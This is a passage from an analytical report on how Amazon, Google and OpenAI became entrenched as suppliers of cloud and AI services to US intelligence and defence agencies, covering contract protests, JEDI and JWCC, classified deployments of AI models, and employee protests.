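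Amazon's cloud business depended on many customers sharing the same standard machines in Amazon's own buildings. The CIA would be the first AWS customer to have the servers on its own premises. In Klein's terms this was a specific investment, because a cloud inside the CIA could not serve anyone outside the intelligence agencies. The contract reduced Amazon's risk by guaranteeing a minimum payment, which Amazon set at $25 million for the first year of service.

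Five companies bid. AT&T and Microsoft protested almost at once that the entry requirements were unfair, and the CIA removed the wording they objected to. It still required bidders to already run a large public cloud. The final choice was between Amazon and IBM.

The CIA rated Amazon higher on its technical demonstration, written proposal, service guarantees and past work, and IBM higher only on management. For a set of sample orders over five years, Amazon's price was $148.1 million and IBM's was $93.9 million. The CIA decided that Amazon was worth the extra $54 million, partly because its approach would "increase the likelihood of customer adoption".

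The CIA also distrusted IBM's low price because the proposed terms could have exposed it to hold-up. IBM wanted a guaranteed minimum of $39 million and the right to ask to restructure the whole agreement after the second year if sales fell short of that minimum. By then agencies would have moved their work onto IBM's cloud, and IBM could have argued for a higher price.

### IBM's protest and the ruling

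Amazon won the contract on 14 February 2013, and IBM protested twelve days later. Part of the dispute concerned a sample order for processing 100 terabytes of data. The bidders had all priced it as a job repeated throughout the year. In its final bid, IBM priced a single run instead, and the CIA raised IBM's price to cover a full year, or 243 runs.

In June the GAO upheld IBM's protest in part. It accepted the CIA's reading of its own request, but found that the CIA did not know how many runs Amazon's price would buy, so it had no common basis for comparing the two companies' prices. The GAO also objected that the CIA, after choosing Amazon, had let it limit its promise of virus-free software to programs Amazon had written itself. The GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the competition.

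Amazon sued in July, and Wheeler ruled in its favour on 7 October 2013. He found that IBM had no real chance of winning, so neither error could have cost it the contract. He also concluded that IBM had changed its price to have grounds for a protest if it lost, which IBM denied. A new competition would have been unfair to Amazon, which would have had to bid against its own winning offer after the CIA had disclosed much of it to IBM.

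Amazon entered classified work by competing for a large CIA contract. It beat a much older government supplier because the agency wanted something Amazon already sold to the public. Amazon had opened separate data centres for unclassified government work in 2011, but its main advantage came from the commercial market.

### One approval leads to another

The CIA's cloud came online in the summer of 2014 for all 17 intelligence agencies (Sverdlik, 2014, *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online*). It sat behind the agencies' own firewall, and Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) called it "a public cloud built on private premises." Douglas Wolfe, then the CIA's chief information officer, called the contract one of the most important technology purchases in recent history.

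Other agencies soon began to use it. Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) quotes Alex Voultepsis, an engineering chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), as saying that the cloud was helping agencies "stuck in heritage systems" to start moving. Two years later, Wolfe's successor, John Edwards, called choosing Amazon "the best decision we've ever made", according to Nextgov's *CIA CIO* (2017). Both men were speaking at events that Amazon organised or sponsored, so their praise is weak evidence of quality but better evidence that officials responsible for secret systems were willing to vouch for Amazon in public. InformationWeek's *Amazon's CIA Win Hurt More Than IBM's Pride* judged that the contract had already made Amazon IBM's equal as a builder of secure systems.

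Amazon calls each group of data centres that it runs as a unit a region. The CIA's cloud became its first Top Secret region and was air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet. In 2017 Amazon added a region for data classified Secret. Intelligence agencies could use it immediately through their existing contract, according to AWS's announcement. Other parts of the government could use it if they had access to a Secret network and their own contract. Amazon could then advertise itself as the first and only commercial cloud provider with regions for every level of classification.

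This is path dependence in Pierson's strict sense, because the first contract made the next step more attractive. Amazon had a customer for the Secret region before it opened, and staff who knew how to run a cloud that outsiders could not reach. For an agency choosing a supplier, an approved region that other agencies already used was also less risky than a promise to build one.

Amazon has since added a second Top Secret region and, on 22 October 2025, a second Secret region, which AWS (2025) says is authorised at IL6. AWS now offers its Secret cloud to cleared private companies as well as agencies, according to the service's web page. Amazon has also announced that it will invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government. Construction is due to start in 2026 and would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's government regions, at all classification levels.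 The ceiling on the 2013 contract was about 1% of that $50 billion.

### JEDI: requirements that few could meet

In 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years that it planned to award to a single company.

Bidders first had to pass a series of "gate" requirements. Among other things, they needed at least three data centres in the United States, at least 150 miles apart, running services already authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security approval for unclassified cloud services. They also had to show that the Pentagon's unclassified work would not make up most of their total cloud usage. The winner would then have about six months to offer Secret services and nine months to offer Top Secret ones. Amazon already had regions at both levels.

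Only Amazon and Microsoft got through. Oracle, which the Pentagon had eliminated, argued in court that the requirements were unlawful, that the Pentagon should have chosen several suppliers, and that former Amazon employees who had worked on the project had conflicts of interest. In July 2019 the Court of Federal Claims found a legal flaw in the Pentagon's case for choosing only one supplier. But Oracle admitted that it could not have met the data centre requirement when bids were due, so the court held that the flaw had not harmed Oracle. The Federal Circuit agreed in September 2020. Oracle then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), but the court declined.

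Oracle lost for much the same reason IBM did in 2013. A court will not overturn a contract for a company that had no substantial chance of winning it, even if the agency made mistakes. A bidder that lacks the right approvals therefore cannot win the contract and usually cannot challenge the award. This rule protects agencies from pointless litigation, but it also favors companies that already have approvals.

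The Pentagon had practical reasons for the requirements. A provider with one data centre could lose everything in a fire or an attack, and a small provider might struggle with sudden wartime demand. But the requirements favoured large companies in general, not just Amazon. Microsoft had the data centres and the unclassified approval, and could afford to build the classified regions it lacked.

### Amazon loses

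In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft over Amazon, although Amazon had run a Top Secret cloud for five years and a Secret one for two. Experience with classified work should have counted heavily in that competition.

Amazon argued in court that President Trump's hostility to the company and its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the decision. If so, JEDI would be weak evidence of the value of Amazon's head start, because Amazon might have won a fair contest. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2020 that the evidence it received showed no White House pressure on the officials who made the choice, but it could not settle the question because White House lawyers had limited what witnesses could answer. Either way, AI labs face the possibility that a technical lead will not protect a supplier the president dislikes.

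A judge halted work on the contract in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021, saying it no longer met the department's needs. Defense News' *Orders flooding in on Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract* (2023) attributes the end of JEDI to the litigation and the allegations of political interference. In 2019, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, had warned that further delay would harm troops (Eversden, 2019, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*). Because the Pentagon had chosen one supplier, the contract was valuable enough for the losing bidders to contest it for years.

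### From one supplier to several

The CIA moved away from a single supplier while JEDI was still in court. In November 2020 it chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for Commercial Cloud Enterprise, a successor to C2S. IBM had fought hard for the original contract. The five companies would compete for orders over as many as fifteen years.

The NSA, by contrast, chose Amazon alone in 2021 for a contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and the GAO upheld part of its complaint and told the agency to reevaluate the bids. The NSA did so and chose Amazon again in 2022. Amazon thus won one of two single-supplier contests of about the same size.

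The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022 it gave places on the contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The four compete for each order, and the contract covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, as Fortune's *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (2022) reported. Oracle had failed to pass the first gate for JEDI. According to the Pentagon agency that runs JWCC, as reported in AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), the providers built environments for more sensitive data over the course of the contract, and most of the work is now at IL5 and IL6. The Pentagon had helped to create Amazon's competitors by giving them a reason to get approval.

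By August 2023 the Pentagon had placed 13 orders worth just over $200 million. Perez reported in *DISA reports growth in JWCC cloud orders* that the total was $2.7 billion by 2025 and had passed $3.9 billion by the end of that fiscal year. By mid-2026 there were 205 orders worth a little over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk.

These totals are what the orders could be worth over their full term. The Pentagon has committed much less, about $1 billion as of September 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Amazon had $564 million of this (55%) and Microsoft had $291 million (28%). Oracle and Google shared the remaining 17%.

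Amazon thus has more than twice the share it would have under an equal split among the four companies. This looks like Pierson's urn, in which the colour that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead without driving out the others. But Amazon also leads the commercial cloud market, where classified approvals count for little, so it would probably have had the largest share even without the CIA contract. The figures don't show how much of its share is due to the contract and how much to its commercial strength.

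### Locked in office by office

In the opinion essay *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach (2026) argues that once a product is embedded in classified systems, "switching costs become close to prohibitive." The cloud contracts support a narrower claim. The CIA and the Pentagon both brought in competitors without having to stop using Amazon, which lost its exclusive position at the CIA but kept the agency as a customer. Adding a second supplier is far cheaper than leaving the first, because existing systems can stay where they are while new work goes elsewhere.

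Moving is harder for a single office with a working system. In 2026 the Missile Defense Agency placed a JWCC order worth $398 million over two and a half years for cloud services outside its own buildings. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists Amazon as the winner and only bidder. Any of the four companies could have bid. The most likely reason the other three did not is that they saw little chance of displacing a system already in place, though nobody has published their reasons.

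The contract does little to help an office that wants to switch suppliers. Its work statement excludes migration services (Department of Defense, 2023), so the office has to find staff or hire another contractor to transfer its programs and data. Having four suppliers keeps the Pentagon as a whole from depending on one company, but much of that dependence remains for each office.

The Pentagon is trying to reduce this dependence in the next contract, which is worth up to $21.6 billion over as long as ten years. Bids were due on 6 October 2026. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that suppliers will have to support moving data and programs in and out of their clouds in standard formats. The main contract is again only for the largest American cloud companies. According to MeriTalk, a companion contract will let smaller firms join while they are still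 seeking security approval, so that agencies can try their products earlier. This would weaken the advantage of having approval first, since a newcomer could win users before it was approved. Jeff Marshall, the official in charge, said that the Pentagon would no longer hand over "the keys to the kingdom" to an industry partner.

### How AI models reach secret networks

A trained AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. A cloud company can offer one on a classified network by copying the file into its Secret or Top Secret region and running it on the machines there. Cleared users reach it over their own secure network. The model service still has to pass security checks, but the lab does not need its own classified data centre.

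Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from several companies. In its investment announcement, Amazon listed Bedrock and Anthropic's Claude among the services that agencies would be able to use in its unclassified, Secret and Top Secret government regions. A lab that joins Bedrock benefits from more than a decade of Amazon's work with the CIA, and its models become available to every agency that already has a contract for the cloud. Google needs this help less because it owns both its models and a cloud with a place on JWCC.

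A lab that uses someone else's cloud for classified work has less to lose by walking out, which eases the hold-up problem. In the earlier hypothetical case, a lab spent $40 million preparing for a $70 million contract, and could then be pushed into accepting a term that cost it up to $40 million. Suppose instead that a cloud company supplies the secure premises and keeps $30 million of the payment. The lab receives $40 million, spends an unrecoverable $10 million adapting its model, and spends $20 million running the service. Its expected profit is still $10 million. After the preparations, staying is worth $20 million to the lab and leaving is worth nothing, so it would now accept a term that cost it up to $20 million, half as much as before.

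The agency also has less to lose if the lab leaves. A service that offers several models makes it easier to replace one with another, so a lab that reaches classified users through Amazon has a weaker hold on its customer than Amazon does. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude left Maven and the underlying cloud in place.

The lab also gives up some control. A Top Secret region is not connected to the internet, so the lab cannot remotely monitor how people use the model, as it can with ordinary customers, or switch the model off. To stop a use it objected to, it would probably need help from the cloud company or the agency.

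Amazon might be reluctant to help a lab withdraw from government work because it has billions of dollars in government contracts at stake, although it is also a major investor in Anthropic. Cloud companies can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025, but Amazon and Google reportedly agreed to limit their ability to do so in Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. If a lab relies on another company's approved cloud, its ability to withdraw may therefore depend on a contract it did not sign.

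## Google: leaving Project Maven and coming back

In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after its employees protested. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Comparing the two decisions can help show what a company loses by leaving early and whether leaving has a lasting effect.

### A small contract with large expectations

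Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military use quickly. Its first task was to pick out objects in drone video, because the armed forces were collecting more footage than their analysts could watch. Google competed with Amazon for a place on the programme, according to VentureBeat (2018), and signed an 18-month contract that September. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the deal as part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

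Google reportedly told employees that the contract was worth $9 million. But in an email published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. The leaked emails also suggested that the work could bring in up to $250 million a year, according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). The first contract, at about $10 million a year, was 4% of that.

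Black also expected Maven to help Google win other work. She wrote that it was "directly related" to a memo she had sent about moving the Pentagon to the cloud. The Intercept, as quoted by Boing Boing (2018), took this as a reference to JEDI, the $10 billion cloud competition the Pentagon had just announced. She also wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". Google would need that certification for almost any later cloud contract, so Maven was worth much more to the company than the contract's price.

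This fits Pierson's strict sense of path dependence. But Google's sales team expected the larger contracts and took the small one partly to reach them, so the company did not drift into the work. The team also wanted to avoid attention. In a September 2017 email quoted by The Intercept (2019), Black wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar". The Pentagon later withheld all 5,000 pages of its documents about Google's role.

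### The protest and the exit

Most employees could not object to the contract until Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018, six months after Google signed it. A staff petition asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). The employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018). More than 4,000 people signed, and about a dozen resigned.

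On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to BloombergQuint's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). She added that Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts, according to a staff email quoted in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google let the contract run out rather than breaking it, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find another supplier.

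Google published a set of AI principles the same month. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The wording appears in Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an account by a research scientist who resigned from Google's main AI lab over the 2026 agreement. The pledge left Google free to sell other things to the armed forces.

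Google dropped out of the JEDI competition that October. Turner attributes this to the principles, but Google said at the time both that it could not be sure the work would fit them and that parts of the contract required certifications it did not have. The missing certifications suggest that Google gave up less than the contract's $10 billion ceiling implies, because it might have failed the entry requirements that eliminated Oracle.

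Google also kept an indirect connection to military AI. In July 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that some employees were worried about the financial and technological help Google was giving other firms that supplied AI to the Pentagon and the police.

### The way back

Google returned first through its cloud business. In 2022 it created Google Public Sector, a subsidiary to sell to American government agencies, and that December it won one of four places on JWCC, the Pentagon's shared cloud contract. In 2024 it gained approval to handle Secret and Top Secret data on a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection. None of these steps required Google to change its principles, and together they gave it the approvals it had lacked in 2018.

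On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passage that ruled out weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". This was a larger reversal for DeepMind than for the rest of the company. According to Turner, Google had promised when it bought the lab in 2014 that its AI would never serve military purposes, and in 2018 DeepMind and its founders had signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

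In July 2025 Google signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Contract documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* show that Google's work included briefing officials on how America's adversaries use AI and leading seminars on responsible use. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based AI service for its staff.

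Hassabis told employees in January 2026 that DeepMind was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts, according to Claw Times's summary of a Business Insider report based on a recording. In March, Google began offering AI agents, which can carry out tasks for users, to the Pentagon's three million staff. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the department was starting with unclassified networks because most users were there, and would then "get to classified and top secret".

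Turner quotes a New York Times report from 18 March 2026 in which people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. Several Google researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. A former official said this added to fears that Google might sign a deal and then "bow out again".

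### The classified agreement

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing contract and allows the Pentagon to connect its own software on classified networks directly to Google's models.

The agreement lets the government use the models for "any lawful governmental purpose". It says the Pentagon "should not" use them to spy on Americans in bulk, or to run autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

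Lawyers who have read the reported wording think the limits are weak. In an X post quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each shot. Domestic surveillance can also be lawful, for example when the government buys personal data from brokers and analyses it with AI.

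OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The comparison is uncertain because, as Bullock points out, OpenAI has published only part of its contract. Google's terms are known mainly from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had still not shown Congress the wording of Google's agreement or seven similar ones.

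### Google's defence

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended the work in a memo the day after the signing. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*, he wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days, and that staying engaged with governments helps democracies benefit from AI. Google had already done classified work on matters such as cyber security and translation for diplomats. Walker also wrote that Google's approach was in line with that of other major labs, and that governments can already use open-source AI for national security.

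The last of these arguments is the weakest, because if free models were good enough for the Pentagon, it would have had little reason to negotiate with Google for months. The comparison with other labs is accurate, but it does not show that the terms are sound, and after each lab signs, the next can make the same argument.

Google also points to its internal reviews. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told staff in January that the test was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Turner objects that Google cannot apply this test to a classified network, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model. The objection is strong for a general-purpose model but weaker for a specific project whose purpose Google knows in advance.

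One recent decision suggests that the reviews do have some effect. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms, although it had advanced in the competition. It cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google seems willing to supply a general model that the military may use for targeting, but not to build a system solely for directing drones.

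### Staff influence in 2018 and 2026

Employees had more warning in 2026 than in 2018 but less influence. In late February, about 250 people, mostly from DeepMind and Google's research division, signed a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They mainly argued that nobody at Google could check how the military was using a model on a classified network. Employees then learned of the signing from the press.

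*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several reasons for the difference. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and who shares the reporter's surname, said that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had made organising harder after Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Google had also dismissed more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests against the Project Nimbus contract with Israel.

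Turner believed that Google would not mind losing 100 ordinary engineers, so Turner focused instead on Dean, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, whose departure would have hurt the company. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment. Senior managers kept insisting that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms, but it later accepted them.

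A Google director left over the contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026), but Turner notes that nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon deal. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified agreement, using sick leave and holiday.

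These departures have not changed the agreement, but Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori helped force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. On 12 November, after talks with the company failed, two British unions asked a government arbitration body to order a ballot on union recognition at DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would be eligible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Google says it has acted in good faith. A recognised union would give staff a permanent way to press their case, which they lacked in 2018 and 2026.

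### Why leaving was cheap and why Google returned

Path dependence explains well why Google could leave in 2018. Its contract was small and about to expire, its security certification was still in progress, and the programme was barely a year old. Palantir soon took over the work. In Klein's terms, Google had made few investments that would lose most of their value if it left, so the Pentagon had little hold over it. But almost any theory predicts that a large company can drop a small contract, so the exit supports path dependence without ruling out many other explanations.

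Google's return is harder to explain by path dependence. The company had a public pledge against weapons work for almost seven years, yet it ended up with terms much like those of OpenAI and xAI. If early steps determined the outcome, Google's withdrawal should have led to a different one. The similarity points to pressures that affected the whole industry.

The risk of refusing probably put more pressure on Google than direct revenue did. The $200 million ceiling on its 2025 agreement is less than a tenth of 1% of the $240 billion in cloud orders it reported in April 2026. Anthropic had just refused similar terms, and the Pentagon had responded by trying to exclude it from military supply chains. Turner warned in an internal memo that Google would give in because it had many government contracts and faced Justice Department antitrust cases. The rest of the industry was moving in the same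 direction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with Pentagon ties had raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

Google won its place on JWCC in 2022, under President Biden, so pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain the whole return. The more likely cause at that stage was the commercial motive Greene had followed in 2017, which was to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in selling cloud services to the government. Leaving Maven interrupted that plan for only a few years.

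The steps Google took after 2022 did make the final one easier. By April 2026 it had a subsidiary for government sales, classified approvals, a Pentagon contract that it could amend, and a model already in use across the department, so it needed no new competition and little preparation. A company starting from nothing would have had to find a sponsor and wait for clearances, which would also have given its employees more time to organise. Industry-wide pressure better explains why Google came back, but the earlier steps help explain how it could sign so quickly.

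Leaving Project Maven may also have weakened Google's bargaining position. If officials suspect that a supplier is ready to leave, it has to reassure them, and one way is to accept terms that give it no veto. This might explain why Google, which once refused military AI work, appears to have agreed to looser limits than OpenAI. But Google also signed two months after OpenAI, when the Pentagon had other suppliers and had shown what it would do to a company that refused. Either of those could also have weakened Google's position.

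Nobody has tested whether Google could leave now. Its withdrawal from the drone contest shows only that it can still drop a project at the trial stage, before the military relies on it. Ending the classified agreement would mean withdrawing a model that military staff were already using, and Google would risk the same treatment Anthropic received.

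## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified networks

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, before it had any large defence contract and a year before Google withdrew its pledge against weapons work. About two years after dropping the ban, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Dropping the ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies barred activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer listed "military and warfare".

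A spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Felix later said OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the company's own account, a modest defensive project was one reason it removed a rule that had covered every kind of military work. OpenAI could have written an exception for cybersecurity, but it deleted the general ban, so later deals needed no further public change of policy unless they involved weapons or injury.

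Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, predicted that the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, thought the company was putting legal compliance ahead of safety. Her reading fits the contract OpenAI signed in 2026, which uses existing law as its main limit.

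The old ban may have been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and American military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Microsoft, a large defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was also reselling OpenAI's software, so the Pentagon could get it without buying from OpenAI directly.

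### Drones and nuclear laboratories

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence contractor, initially to work on defences against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help detect, assess and respond to attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Responding to a drone usually means jamming it or shooting it down, so this work was much closer to weapons than the work with DARPA.

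The companies presented the project as a way to protect American and allied personnel, which was easier to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against injuring people. Their press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), limited the initial work to drones and similar devices. But it also listed crewed aircraft among the threats that forces face, and a system that helps to shoot down such aircraft can kill people.

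In January 2025 OpenAI offered its models to about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories and agreed to work with Microsoft to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The laboratories are government research centres, some of which design America's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory said Venado would move to a classified network and also serve the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on testing an earlier model's reasoning.

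Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, on the classified network, by 28 August 2025. OpenAI therefore had a model in classified use six months before its agreement with the Pentagon. The laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon relied on their experience. Still, if OpenAI needed a facility clearance for this work, the Pentagon would not normally have had to repeat the vetting.

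### A pilot worth up to $200 million

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a $200 million prototype agreement on 16 June 2025 to develop AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" (Department of Defense, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) announced the award the same day, calling it a pilot programme and giving health care for military families, procurement data and cyber defence as examples. The announcement did not mention warfighting, and it said that all uses had to follow OpenAI's policies.

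A Pentagon official said the next day that more such partnerships were coming, according to DefenseScoop. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together, each worth up to $200 million.

Public records show very little of that money. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the start, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov shows that by the end of March 2026 the agreement had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and its recorded value had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may be paying for OpenAI's models through other contracts, but the pilot's revenue alone is too small to explain why OpenAI would find it hard to leave.

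A less noticed agreement was worth more. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, awarded OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that this was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Cyber Command's former chief, Paul Nakasone, sits on OpenAI's board. Prototype agreements fall outside the government's main procurement rules, so its public spending website doesn't list them. Another database listed them, but in early 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires a login. Outsiders following a lab's path into military work may therefore miss some steps.

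### How the prototype agreements deepened

In September 2026 The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The heavily redacted documents cover all four companies' agreements and later amendments, and describe a much closer relationship than a sale of software.

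All four labs agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models worked, how customers used them and what future models might do. Some of the briefings would be classified. Engineers and policy experts from each company would also join officials in tabletop exercises, discussions of how people would act in an imagined situation.

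The purpose was to improve the models step by step for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The contract therefore built in Pierson's learning effect. After a year, a lab understands the military's problems better than a newcomer does, and officials have begun to plan around models the lab hasn't yet released. Much of what the lab learns is useless to its other customers, so in Klein's terms it is an investment that loses value if the relationship ends.

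The Pentagon gave all four companies these terms, so none gained an obvious lead over the others. The arrangement made the Pentagon less dependent on any single lab and drew most of the leading American labs closer to it.

The labs also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent experts should judge the risks. Her objection is reasonable where the Pentagon has no other source of advice. But nobody outside a lab knows much about its unreleased models, so officials would need the lab's information even if independent experts judged the risks.

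The Pentagon then expanded the agreements through amendments. Newer versions of the contracts list extra products and services that the companies must deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. An amendment requires no new competition and is much less visible than a new contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating one of these amendments.

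OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 is the clearest example of this widening. In June 2025 the Pentagon expected the work to happen mainly around Washington. Under the amendment, OpenAI would place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models, and the Pentagon could send these engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. They are forward-deployed engineers like Palantir's, and they give OpenAI the same advantage.

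Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, argues that the papers cast doubt on the limits the labs say they have set, since the labs had already agreed to work on autonomous systems. But "autonomous systems" is too vague a phrase to prove that, because it could mean weapons, software that defends a network, or a drone that carries supplies.

The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government fully redacted. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the difference does not show that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than they did.

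### The dispute over refusals

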